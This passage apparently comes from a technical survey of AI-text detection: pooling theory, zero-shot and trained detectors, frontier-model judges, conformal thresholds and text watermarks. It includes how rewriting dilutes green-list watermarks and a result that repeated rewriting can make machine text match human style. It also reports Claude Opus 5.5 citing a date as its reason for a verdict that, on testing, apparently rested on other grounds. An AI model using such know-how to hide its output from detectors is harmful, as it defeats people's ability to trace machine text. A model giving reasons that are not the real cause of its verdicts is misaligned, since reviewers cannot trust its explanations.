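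Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, objected that a tester often has more than one text. Their example is a Twitter account that could belong to a bot or a person. Its posts together form one large observation, so the relevant TV is between the distributions of the whole collection. Adding texts can't reduce this distance. If the texts are independent and the two sources differ at all, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as more are added.

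The reason is that the smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* is never more than *a*ᵅ*b*¹⁻ᵅ, for any *α* between 0 and 1. The minimum total error, 1 − TV, equals the sum over all texts of the smaller of *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*). It is therefore at most the sum of *P*(*x*)ᵅ*Q*(*x*)¹⁻ᵅ. For *n* independent texts this sum is raised to the power *n*, and choosing the best *α* gives

1 − TVₙ ≤ exp(−*nC*), where *C* = −log min over *α* of Σ *P*(*x*)ᵅ*Q*(*x*)¹⁻ᵅ.

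The number *C* is the Chernoff information, and no test can make the total error shrink at a faster rate. It applies when the tester wants both errors to shrink together, whereas Stein's lemma applies when the false-positive rate is fixed, so *C* is never larger than either KL divergence. In the four-passage language, *C* is 0.296. The total error is 45% with one passage and at most 5.2% with ten independent passages.

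Chakraborty and colleagues also tried pooling on real text. They trained a simple word-count classifier, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 with single texts to 0.97 with pairs from the same source. The rise is larger than the theory would normally predict. If the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, adding two independent scores raises an AUROC of 0.73 to only about 0.81. Something else probably contributed, such as the larger number of training examples that pairing creates.

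### How many texts are enough

The number of texts a tester needs depends on how the sources differ as well as on their TV. Suppose that half of human posts and 60% of machine posts contain a question, and that the two kinds are otherwise identical. TV is 0.1, and the tester has to count questions and compare the share with a threshold of about 55%. Suppose instead that the machine uses a certain phrase in 10% of its posts, that people never use it, and that the machine's other posts follow the same distribution as human posts. TV is again 0.1, but a single occurrence of the phrase shows that the source is a machine. The table gives the number of independent posts needed to reduce the total error to 5%.

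| TV for one post | Sources differ in a common feature | Sources differ in a tell-tale phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 380 | 29 |
| 0.01 | about 38,000 | 299 |

According to the main theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues, if TV for one text is *δ*, reaching an AUROC of *ε* requires a number of texts of order

(1/*δ*²) · log( 1/(1 − *ε*) ).

They write this number with the symbol Ω, which marks it as necessary, but their proof shows that it is sufficient. The proof uses a test that counts how many of the *n* texts belong to a set that the machine produces more often than people do, by a margin of *δ*. With a threshold halfway between the expected counts for human and machine text, each error rate is at most exp(−*nδ*²/2). This test therefore succeeds with that many texts, but another may need far fewer.

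The proof also assumes that the ideal test always reaches the upper limit on the AUROC. Using the lower limit 1/2 + TV/2 corrects this and changes only the constant. With this correction, (2/*δ*²) · log(1/(1 − *ε*)) texts are always enough. For a *δ* of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, that is 921 texts, while the tester who knows the tell-tale phrase needs only 38.

The phrase is the best case for the tester. For any two sources, TV for *n* independent texts is at most 1 − (1 − *δ*)ⁿ, and with the phrase it equals this bound. The tester therefore always needs at least on the order of 1/*δ* texts, and on the order of 1/*δ*² texts are always enough.

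The squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all texts of (√*P*(*x*) − √*Q*(*x*))², determines where a pair of sources falls in this range. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that if both sources are equally likely beforehand, the number of texts needed is of order log(1/error) divided by this distance. The squared distance is at least TV² and at most 2·TV (*Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, 2022). In the examples with a TV of 0.1, it is 0.010 for the common feature and 0.103 for the phrase.

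If machine accounts are rare, the tester needs stronger evidence before accusing one, which normally means more texts. Pensia and colleagues show an exception when machines sometimes use a phrase that people never use. Seeing the phrase once is conclusive, so the tester can catch, say, nine in ten machine accounts with on the order of 1/*δ* texts, however rare those accounts are. If human accounts are the rare ones, the tester needs more texts the rarer they are, because only a long absence of the phrase can identify a person.

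The two theorems of 2023 are therefore compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound also holds for a collection of texts if TV refers to the whole collection. A better model reduces *δ*, and the tester can compensate with more texts. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compare the two results in the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* and describe the required number of texts as growing exponentially with the overlap between the sources. The formula implies slower growth, since halving *δ* quadruples 1/*δ*². They also note that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. Detection is impossible if the imitation is perfect, and unreliable if the tester has far fewer than 1/*δ* texts.

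### What pooling requires

The tester has to know which texts share a source. If a machine writes only a random tenth of an account's posts and humans write the rest, TV for each post falls to a tenth of what it would be if the machine wrote them all. The tester then needs about ten times as many posts for the tell-tale phrase and about a hundred times as many for the common feature. A campaign can also spread its posts over many accounts, with only a few on each, so the tester needs other evidence to group them.

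The texts also have to be sufficiently independent, because a hundred copies of one post contain no more evidence than a single copy. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers texts that fall into groups, for example by topic, with dependence inside each group. Dependence adds a term to the number of texts required, and that term grows with the number of texts. For a *δ* of 0.1 and groups of ten, the proof works only if the strength of dependence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below about 0.056. Above that level it gives no guarantee for any number of texts. The tester can avoid the problem by using one text from each group, but this discards nine tenths of the material. It also doesn't help if every post comes from the same template, since there is then only one group.

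Finally, the source has to stay fixed. Suppose an operator picks one of two prompts at random for each post, and one prompt produces a question 60% of the time and the other 40%. The average is 50%, the same as for people, so counting questions in more posts doesn't help detection.

Pooling also magnifies mistakes about human writing. In the example of the common feature, the tester flags any account that asks a question in more than 55% of its posts. A person who asks one in 56% of posts has a 65% chance of being wrongly flagged after 380 posts and a 98% chance after 10,000. The error becomes more likely with more posts because the test compares this person with an average that doesn't describe them.

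Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied a general form of this problem, in which a share of the observations doesn't follow the assumed distribution. The classical remedy, introduced by Peter Huber in 1965, is to cap each observation's likelihood ratio so that no single observation can dominate the result. The tester has to choose the caps according to the expected share of contaminated observations. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed two sources for which, if the tester underestimates this share even very slightly, the sum of the test's false-positive and miss rates approaches 100% as the number of observations grows, which is no better than guessing. Overestimating the share is safe, but can greatly increase the number of observations needed.

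### Many writers and many models

Schnell rejects the idea that human writing has one distribution. A mathematician proving a lemma, a child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce text with different distributions. Machine text varies too, with the model, the prompt, the settings and any later editing. Schnell therefore replaces *P* and *Q* with two families of distributions. A general detector has to work for every pair of human and machine distributions it might encounter, including the closest pair.

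A hypothesis that covers a whole family of distributions is called composite. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this idea to universities, where the null hypothesis is that a particular student wrote the essay, in a style the examiner doesn't know. The writer's style is also unknown when the text comes from an unfamiliar account or news site. Garland derives three limits for detectors that judge a single text, all from the fact that a detector's flagging rates for two sources can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between them.

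The first limit is on the false-positive rate averaged over all writers. Suppose the writing of 10% of students has a TV of at most 0.05 from machine text. A detector that catches 80% of machine texts must then flag each of these students' own work at least 75% of the time. Even if it never flags anyone else, its average false-positive rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. Conversely, a university that accepts an average rate of 1% could catch at most 15% of machine texts. This limit disappears if such students are rare enough. If they are 1% of the population, the detector could flag all of them and no one else, and its average rate would still be 1%.

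The second limit applies when the false-positive rate is capped for each student individually. If no student may face a rate above 1%, and the student whose writing is closest to machine text is at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine texts. This holds even if every other student's writing is very different from machine text.

The third limit is that a group's average false-positive rate is at least the detector's true-positive rate minus the TV between machine text and the group's pooled writing. Garland uses it to explain why detectors have often flagged people who write in a second language. Schnell describes the best-known case, a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. But poor detectors would produce the same result even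 if the TV were large. Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test. These detectors showed no evidence of bias against non-native writers and separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, so the overlap between the two was small, at least in that setting.

The limits are valid, but nobody has measured the distances in the examples. Garland calls the numbers illustrative but also defends them as plausible, citing estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for human writing as a whole. Garland treats these estimates as an upper limit for the students whose writing is closest to machine text. A remark in the paper's own appendix implies that the inequality runs the other way, because the distance for a whole group is at most the average distance of its members. For example, if one writer asks a question in every post, another never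 does, and a machine does so in half of its posts, the two writers' combined output matches the machine's exactly, even though each writer has a TV of 0.5 from it.

The same example resolves an apparent disagreement about diversity. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that human diversity helps the detector, since a model would struggle to reproduce the full range of human writing, while Garland argues that it hurts. Diversity makes it harder to imitate the population as a whole, but an imitator needs to resemble only one plausible writer. If the tester must avoid accusing that writer, it doesn't help that the machine's text differs from everyone else's.

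More texts from the same author would help in the example, because after a few posts the tester would see that one writer always asks a question and the other never does. But if the two share an account and take turns at random, their posts are indistinguishable from the machine's. The theory has to include such mixtures when writers can share an account. Vallinayagam and colleagues note that the number of texts needed depends on the smallest Hellinger distance between the families if both contain all mixtures of their members. Samples of a known author's earlier work narrow the human family and can increase this distance, which is why Garland recommends that universities build writing profiles.

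### Rewriting towards a human distribution

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, August 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated rewriting can bring the distribution of machine texts as close as desired to a chosen human style while preserving their content. The influence of the original machine text fades exponentially with the number of rewrites, and the remaining error depends on how much human writing is available as a guide. The paper does not test this result on real text.

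The main version of the theorem assumes that human writing belongs to the family of distributions that the rewriting can reach. In this family, a language model scores each acceptable wording of a message. The probability that a person chooses a wording depends only on these scores and on one number, the same for every subject, that measures how strongly the person favours high scores. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that training the scoring model on human text doesn't ensure that people write this way.

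There are good reasons to doubt that people write as the assumption requires. It requires them to choose two wordings with equal scores equally often. If a model gives the same score to a sentence with "while" and one with "whilst", but a writer prefers "while" 90% of the time, every distribution in the family still gives each version 50%. A total variation distance (TV) of 0.4 therefore remains however often the text is rewritten. The assumption also excludes writers who avoid high-scoring clichés, because a wording with a higher score can never be less likely than one with a lower score.

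A second version of the theorem drops this assumption, but its guarantee requires far more human writing. The number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of acceptable wordings, and every sample must be a human text that expresses the same message. A message of ten sentences, each with ten possible versions, has ten billion wordings. A campaign with that many suitable human texts would have little need for machine-written ones. The theorem establishes only that this number of samples is sufficient, so a better method might need fewer.

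Even if the main assumption is true, the imitator needs more human writing when the tester can pool texts, because small errors in the imitation accumulate and can be detected together. Combining the paper's error estimate with Pinsker's inequality shows that the human writing required for a given level of protection grows in proportion to the number of texts the tester can pool. To hide a thousand texts as well as one, the imitator would need about a thousand times as many human samples. However, the tester would need an equally accurate description of the human target, which is hard to obtain if the campaign imitates a writer the tester has never studied.

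## How working detectors score a text

Testers can't calculate the likelihood ratio that the ideal test requires, because they don't know the distribution of human text and rarely know which model or prompt might have produced a suspicious article. Working detectors therefore use an approximate score. A detector works better the more closely its score ranks texts in the order the ratio would.

Zero-shot detectors calculate the score from the predictions of an existing language model, without labelled examples. Trained detectors are classifiers that learn from texts labelled as human or machine, and the leading commercial products work this way. By 2026 a tester could also ask a general-purpose model whether a text was machine-written.

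### Scores from an existing language model

The simplest zero-shot score is the average log-likelihood. The tester runs the text through an openly available model such as GPT-2 and averages the logarithms of the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ that it gives to the tokens:

*L* = ( log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ ) / *n*.

This score is the negative logarithm of the perplexity, so a high value suggests that a machine wrote the text. It uses the available model in place of the unknown generator and doesn't use the human distribution.

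A related method uses the ranks of tokens. The most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on. A low average log-rank suggests that a machine wrote the text. Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues built their 2019 tool GLTR on this idea. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GLTR counts the tokens in the model's top 10, top 100, top 1,000 and beyond, and a simple classifier uses the four counts. An early version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the standard deviation of perplexity from sentence to sentence, because machine text tends to be more uniform.

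Log-likelihood and log-rank can't show whether a text is predictable because of its writer or its subject. In a standard contract clause, nearly every word is predictable from the ones before it, whoever wrote the clause. Later methods therefore compare the text with alternatives to it.

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, creates the alternatives by rewriting. A second model replaces short stretches of the text *x*, many times over, and the score is

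*D* = log *q*(*x*) − average of log *q*(*x̃*) over the rewritten versions *x̃*.

The *Survey on Plagiarism Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the premise that machine text mostly lies where the model's log probability has negative curvature. Such a text is near a local peak in probability, so almost any small change lowers its probability. Changes to a human text are more likely to raise the probability in some versions and lower it in others, so *D* is smaller.

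Scoring every rewritten version is slow. Fast-DetectGPT, by Guangsheng Bao and colleagues, keeps the preceding tokens fixed at each position and considers every token that the model could have chosen there. Its score is

*F* = ( log *q*(*x*) − *μ* ) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability if the model drew a fresh token at each position. If one model supplies both the draws and the probabilities, *F* is the number of standard deviations by which the text's surprise falls below its expected value. Mudireddy and colleagues' test for a known generator makes the same comparison. Text drawn from the model's full probabilities has an average score of zero. Discarding unlikely tokens raises the score, and human word choices usually lower it. A contract clause has little surprise, but the model also expects little, so its score stays near zero.

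Suppose a text begins "The ferry" and continues "was late again." At each position, the model assigns probabilities to only four candidates: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the expected surprise is 1.75 bits.

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprise | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1.75 bits |
| late | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1.75 bits |
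| again | 1/4 | 2 | 2 bits | 1.75 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1.75 bits |
| Total | | | 5 bits | 7 bits |

The average log-likelihood is −5/4 = −1.25 bits, and the average log-rank is 0.25. The surprise at each position has a variance of 0.6875, so the total over four positions has a standard deviation of √2.75, or 1.66. Fast-DetectGPT's score is therefore (7 − 5)/1.66 = 1.2. If the text had continued "was empty today." and the model had given "empty" and "today" probabilities of 1/8 each, the total surprise would be 8 bits and the score −0.6. Four tokens are too few to conclude anything from this difference. But if a text with the same variance at each position averaged half a bit per token below expectation over 100 tokens, as the first sentence does over four, its score would be 6.0.

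Binoculars, which *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced, brings in a second model, *q*′, and takes a ratio:

*B* = ( surprise of the text under *q* ) / ( expected surprise under *q* of tokens drawn from *q*′ ).

A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Suppose *q*′ assigns equal probability to the four candidates in the ferry example. The expected surprise is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits per token, or 9 bits in total. The first sentence gets a ratio of 5/9 = 0.56 and the alternative gets 8/9 = 0.89.

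The denominator helps when an unusual prompt has produced an unusual text. If someone asks a model for a story about a lighthouse keeper who breeds scorpions, the detector scores the text without the prompt, so the story's perplexity will be higher, perhaps as high as that of human writing. But the odd context also makes the next word harder for the models to predict, which raises the denominator and partly offsets the higher perplexity.

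By late 2026 researchers mostly used these scores as baselines. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) still computed log-likelihood and log-rank with GPT-2, and Binoculars with Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. In *GPTZero* (2026), Adam, Cui and colleagues argue that open detectors of this kind now do poorly on some kinds of text because they rely on older models and need an open model whose predictions match the output of closed commercial ones. GPTZero sells a competing product, but the explanation fits the theory that the less the available model resembles the real generator, the worse it works as a substitute.

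Newer likelihood-based methods learn part of the score from examples. *AdaDetectGPT* learns a function that it applies to the log probabilities, because the raw values need not be the best evidence. *SPADE* (2026) comes closer to the form of the ideal test. It trains two soft prompts, sequences of learned numbers that take the place of words in front of a text, while the language model itself stays unchanged. Training pushes the "AI" prompt to make machine texts more probable than human texts by at least a set margin, and the "human" prompt to do the opposite. For either prompt *c*, the method can calculate how much the prompt helps the model to predict the text, log *q*(*x*|*c*) − log *q*(*x*). Subtracting the human prompt's value from the AI prompt's cancels the second term and leaves

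log *q*(*x*|AI prompt) − log *q*(*x*|human prompt).

This has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, with two prompted versions of one model in place of the two unknown sources.

### How companies build trained detectors

A classifier can learn the likelihood ratio without learning either distribution. If it trains on equal numbers of human and machine texts and learns perfectly, its output for a text *x* is the probability that *x* is machine-written, *s* = *Q*(*x*)/(*P*(*x*) + *Q*(*x*)). Then *s*/(1 − *s*) equals *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), the ratio in the ideal test. But *P* and *Q* are now the distributions of human and machine texts in the training collection. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the machine texts are political essays, the classifier can tell them apart by topic.

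Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers on two public collections of text, using 30 features such as vocabulary size and repetition. The human texts in one collection were largely fiction, while the other drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The classifiers did well on the collection they were trained on but much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and generators. The most influential features also differed greatly between the collections, which suggests that the classifiers had partly learned how each collection was put together.

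Pangram Labs, a detection company, tries to prevent this with a technique its engineers call synthetic mirroring. For a human text, they have a language model write a counterpart of the same kind, such as another review of the same restaurant with a similar length and rating. The classifier then can't tell the two apart by subject and has to use differences in the writing. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) state in *Pangram 3.1* that the company generates all its machine training texts this way.

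Pairing human texts with machine texts on the same subject, called mirroring, doesn't by itself produce a very low false-positive rate. Once a detector is wrong about only one human text in 10,000, a random batch of 100,000 more contains about ten that it would get wrong, so most of the batch does little to improve it. Pangram therefore runs the current detector over large collections of human text, adds the false positives to the training set and retrains, repeating the cycle several times. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) attributes the detector's accuracy to the combination of this search, called hard negative mining, with mirroring. The combination helps because a human text that looks machine-written is most informative next to a machine text on the same subject.

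Pangram 3.1 started as a language model. Its developers replaced next-token prediction with a classification layer that outputs a level of AI involvement, then trained the modified model for three days on eight graphics processors. They paraphrased, translated and cropped some training texts to make the detector robust to such changes. They also weighted errors on human and machine text differently and, after training, shifted the detector's outputs towards "human", aiming to make false positives one-fifth as likely as misses.

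GPTZero follows a similar plan, though Adam and colleagues keep its architecture secret. The company collects public human and machine texts and generates more with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Before training, its staff look for accidental differences between the human and machine texts, such as formatting. If only the machine texts kept their bullet points, a classifier could learn to detect bullet points. Users can dispute a result, and the company groups the disputed documents to find subjects that its training data covers poorly.

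Both companies now also train on mixed text. GPTZero divides its "AI" class into pure AI text, human text that a model has polished, and AI text that a model has paraphrased. To create polished examples, Adam and colleagues have a model improve a human document, then measure how much of the original wording remains. They discard the result if the model has changed almost nothing, since training on it could lead the detector to flag ordinary human writing. They also discard it if so little remains that the model might as well have written the text from scratch. A second output scores each sentence separately.

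*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the Pangram detector that is better at finding where machine text begins and ends. Utomo describes the procedure in *Pangram 4* (2026), based on the company's documentation. The detector cuts a document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and estimates whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It averages the estimates where windows overlap, finds the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole document and rounds the boundaries to complete sentences. Because each estimate depends on the surrounding text, the same paragraph can get different labels in different excerpts. Utomo cites a teacher who was confused when paragraphs marked human in one section turned red in another section that included most of the same text.

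New language models change *Q*, so the companies have to keep retraining their detectors. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 in May partly to catch more text from the newest Claude and GPT models.

### Asking a frontier model

Researchers long dismissed the idea of asking a chatbot whether a human or an AI wrote a text, because earlier models tended to give the same answer whatever the text and did worse than trained detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the best general-purpose models had become competitive with the detector Pangram 4.1 on about 36,000 documents. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram.

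The model receives a single document and a fixed prompt, with no examples, web access or other tools. Its task is to judge who wrote the prose and, separately, who originated the ideas. For each major feature of the text, the model must state whether it points to a person or an AI, rate its strength, quote a passage that shows it and explain why it matters. It then weighs the evidence, names the deciding factors and estimates the AI's share of the prose and of the ideas from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues counted a share of 0.5 or more as AI.

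This procedure doesn't calculate a likelihood ratio, at least not explicitly. The model was trained on much human and machine writing, and its answer depends on what it learned about how they differ. The procedure also costs less than might be expected. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

Asking for reasons improved the verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy in judging who had the ideas rose by more than ten percentage points on texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas. Unlike a bare score, the reasons also give a human reviewer something to check. Different models largely cited the same passages and interpreted them the same way, for example treating hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. They agreed less on which evidence was decisive.

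A stated reason may not be the real cause of a verdict, however. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models became common as evidence that a text was human. This is weak evidence, since a model can write about any year. On texts in which a model had written up human ideas, Opus judged the prose correctly 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it cited such a date. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they repeated the prompt. Opus may therefore have reached its verdict on other grounds and cited the date to support it. The same edit did affect a weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switching 29 of its 190 verdicts on ideas from human to AI.

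### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Whatever the source of the score, the tester needs a threshold. Conformal calibration finds one with a guaranteed false-positive rate, even for a poor score. The tester sets aside *m* human texts that played no part in training and scores them. Janga and Zhan give the formula for a new text *x*:

*p*(*x*) = ( 1 + number of held-out texts that score at least as high as *x* ) / ( *m* + 1 ).

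To limit false positives to 1%, the tester flags *x* if *p*(*x*) is at most 0.01. Suppose seven of 999 held-out texts score at least as high as *x*. Then *p*(*x*) is 8/1,000, or 0.008, and the tester flags the text. With fewer than 99 held-out texts, *p*(*x*) is always above 0.01, so the tester would never flag anything.

If *x* is human and comes from the same pool as the other 999 texts, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The detector flags *x* only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false positive is 10/1,000. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve, and it requires no knowledge of how people write.

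The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new text and the held-out texts would be equally probable in any order. This is true if someone draws all of them at random from one collection and picks the test text at random. It fails if the new text comes from a different genre. Janga and Zhan set a common threshold for a mixture of Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. On 50-token passages scored by log-likelihood, the actual rate was 13.2% for Wikipedia and 0.8% for news. The guarantee was valid for the mixture, but a moderator who screened only Wikipedia articles would have made more than twice as many false accusations as the limit allowed.

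Other kinds of selection can cause the same failure. Posts that users have reported as suspicious aren't a random sample of human posts, and many posts by one person aren't a random sample of writers. Setting a separate threshold for each genre restores the guarantee within that genre, if the tester can identify the genre and has enough human examples of it. Janga and Zhan set separate thresholds for different text lengths, using a method they credit to Zhu and colleagues.

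It is hard to confirm that humans wrote recent examples. A few machine texts among the held-out examples will usually do little harm to human writers, because their high scores raise the score needed to flag a text as machine-written. However, the detector then misses more machine text.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out texts, so a particular set can give a false-positive rate above the limit. In simulations with 1,000 held-out texts and a 1% limit, the actual rate for 200-token texts was usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee covers only human texts, so it doesn't show that the detector catches any machine text.

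### Why "98% AI" need not be a probability

A *p*-value of 0.008 means that 0.8% of human texts would score at least as high. It doesn't mean there is a 99.2% probability that a machine wrote the text, because that probability also depends on how common machine text is.

Even a perfect classifier's output is correct only for collections with the same mix of human and machine texts as its training data. If it trained on equal numbers of each, an output of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 98/2 = 49. In a collection where only 1% of texts are machine-written, the odds that the text is machine-written are then 49 × 1/99, a probability of about 33%. Schnell gives a similar example for a detector that only flags texts. If it catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and 1% of all essays are machine-written, only 16% of its flags are correct.

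A displayed percentage may also measure how much of a text is labelled as machine-written. Adam and colleagues point out that "50% AI" could express certainty that a machine wrote half the document, or a 50% chance that a machine wrote all of it. GPTZero separates these meanings with a mixed class, to which it can assign a high probability. Pangram 4 reports what fraction of a document's characters it classifies as human, AI-assisted and AI-generated, so 98% AI-generated means that nearly all the text received that label, not that the label has a 98% chance of being right.

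For each passage, Pangram 4 also calculates a score that combines amount and probability. According to Utomo, the formula is

score = probability of "AI-generated" + ½ × probability of "AI-assisted".

A score of 0.5 can mean either that the detector classified a passage with high confidence as written by a person and then edited by a model, or that it rated the passage as equally likely to be entirely human or entirely machine-written. Pangram shows a confidence level of high, medium or low beside the score, but according to its documentation, this level, like the score, isn't a calibrated probability. It reflects how much higher the detector rates one label than the others, and it can be high even when that label is wrong.

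## Watermarks and stored outputs

The false-positive rate of an ordinary detector depends on how people write, which nobody can fully describe. A company that runs a language model can avoid this difficulty by adding a watermark to the output. A watermark is a statistical pattern set by a secret key, and a tester with the key can look for it directly. The company can instead store everything the model writes and search for a match. Either method detects only the output of companies that use it.

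### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that divides the vocabulary into two lists before the model generates each token. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token. This number determines which tokens go on the green list, which contains a share *γ* of the vocabulary. The rest go on the red list. In the strictest version, the model uses only green tokens. If *γ* is 0.5, a person who doesn't know the lists picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 in a row is about 1 in 65,536.

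The strict rule damages the text, because "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack". A softer version adds a constant *δ* to the raw score of every green token before the model turns its scores into probabilities. With *δ* = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If a green token and a red token each had a probability of 50%, the green one now has 88%. But if "Obama" is red and had a probability of 99%, it still has at least 93%.

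To test a text of *T* tokens, the tester recreates the lists, counts the green tokens *g* and calculates

*z* = ( *g* − *γT* ) / √( *Tγ*(1 − *γ*) ).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in text written without knowledge of the lists. A threshold of *z* = 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The tester doesn't need the language model or the prompt.

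With *γ* = 0.5, a 200-token text that is 65% green has 130 green tokens. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is 4.2. The table gives *z* for other cases.

| Green tokens | *z* at 50 tokens | *z* at 200 tokens | Length at which *z* reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.2 | 8.5 | about 45 tokens |
| 65% | 2.1 | 4.2 | about 180 tokens |
| 55% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1,600 tokens |

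If rewriting lowers the green share from 65% to 55%, the excess over chance falls to a third of its original size, and detection needs nine times as much text. At the lengths in the last column, the average watermarked text only just reaches the threshold, so about half would be missed. If tokens are independent, catching about 98% of watermarked texts takes roughly 390 tokens at a green share of 65% and 3,600 at 55%.

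Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the soft version with *γ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 2 on about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% reached the threshold. Most of those that fell short were predictable texts, including passages the model had memorised from human writing. The test detected every text in the three quarters with the least predictable wording.

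The watermark tolerates some editing. Changing a token can turn both it and the next token red, because each token's list depends on the token before it. In an all-green text of 1,000 tokens, an editor who knew the lists could create 400 red tokens with 200 changes, but *z* would still be 6.3. An editor who didn't know the lists would create only about 200 red tokens with as many changes.

The stated false-positive rate assumes that green tokens in human text behave like independent coin flips. Repetition breaks this assumption, because if "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time. A person who repeats a slogan could get a high score by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the *z*-test's actual false-positive rate was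 consistently above its theoretical value in tests, so a tester should still check the threshold on human text.

### SynthID-Text

A green list makes some words more likely at the expense of others. SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. It picks each token by a knockout tournament, which *MirrorMark* (2026) describes step by step. With *L* rounds, the program draws 2ᴸ candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The key and the preceding few tokens give every token a random value in each round. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, and the last one left becomes the next token.

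Thirty layers would require over a billion candidates, but the program can calculate the result without drawing them. If the values are bits, 0 or 1, each layer changes a token's probability according to a formula given in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026):

new probability = old probability × ( 1 + *g* − *r* ),

where *g* is the token's bit and *r* is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Suppose the next word could be "overcast" or "grey", each with a probability of 1/2, and only "overcast" has a bit of 1. Then *r* is 1/2, and the layer raises "overcast" to 3/4 and lowers "grey" to 1/4. After different preceding words, the key is just as likely to favour "grey", so each word keeps its probability of 1/2 on average.

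The tester recalculates the bits of the words in the text and checks whether they contain too many ones. In human text each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the writer's style. In watermarked text, the formula implies that the chosen token's bit in the first layer is 1 with probability

1/2 + ( 1 − Σ*p*² ) / 4,

where Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the candidates. For two equally likely words this is 62.5%. After "My name", where GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, it is at most 52%, which is barely different from human text.

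Predictable text carries little watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text and gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word. Computer code often has to be exact too. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, the watermark can affect only the corrections.

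Each added layer provides further evidence from the same word choice, but less than the layer before it. The chance of a 1 is 62.5% in the first layer. Once that layer has moved the two words' probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4, the chance in the next layer is 59.4%. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that such a decline occurs in every layered watermark that preserves the average probabilities.

SynthID-Text's developers therefore proposed a score that gives the later layers less weight (*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, 2025). According to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), this score performs about as well as a simple average of the bits, but its distribution for human text has no exact formula. The developers also offer a Bayesian detector trained on examples of human and watermarked text. *TextSeal* (2026)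 replaces this detector with a *z*-test in its evaluation, because in legal or regulatory use a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

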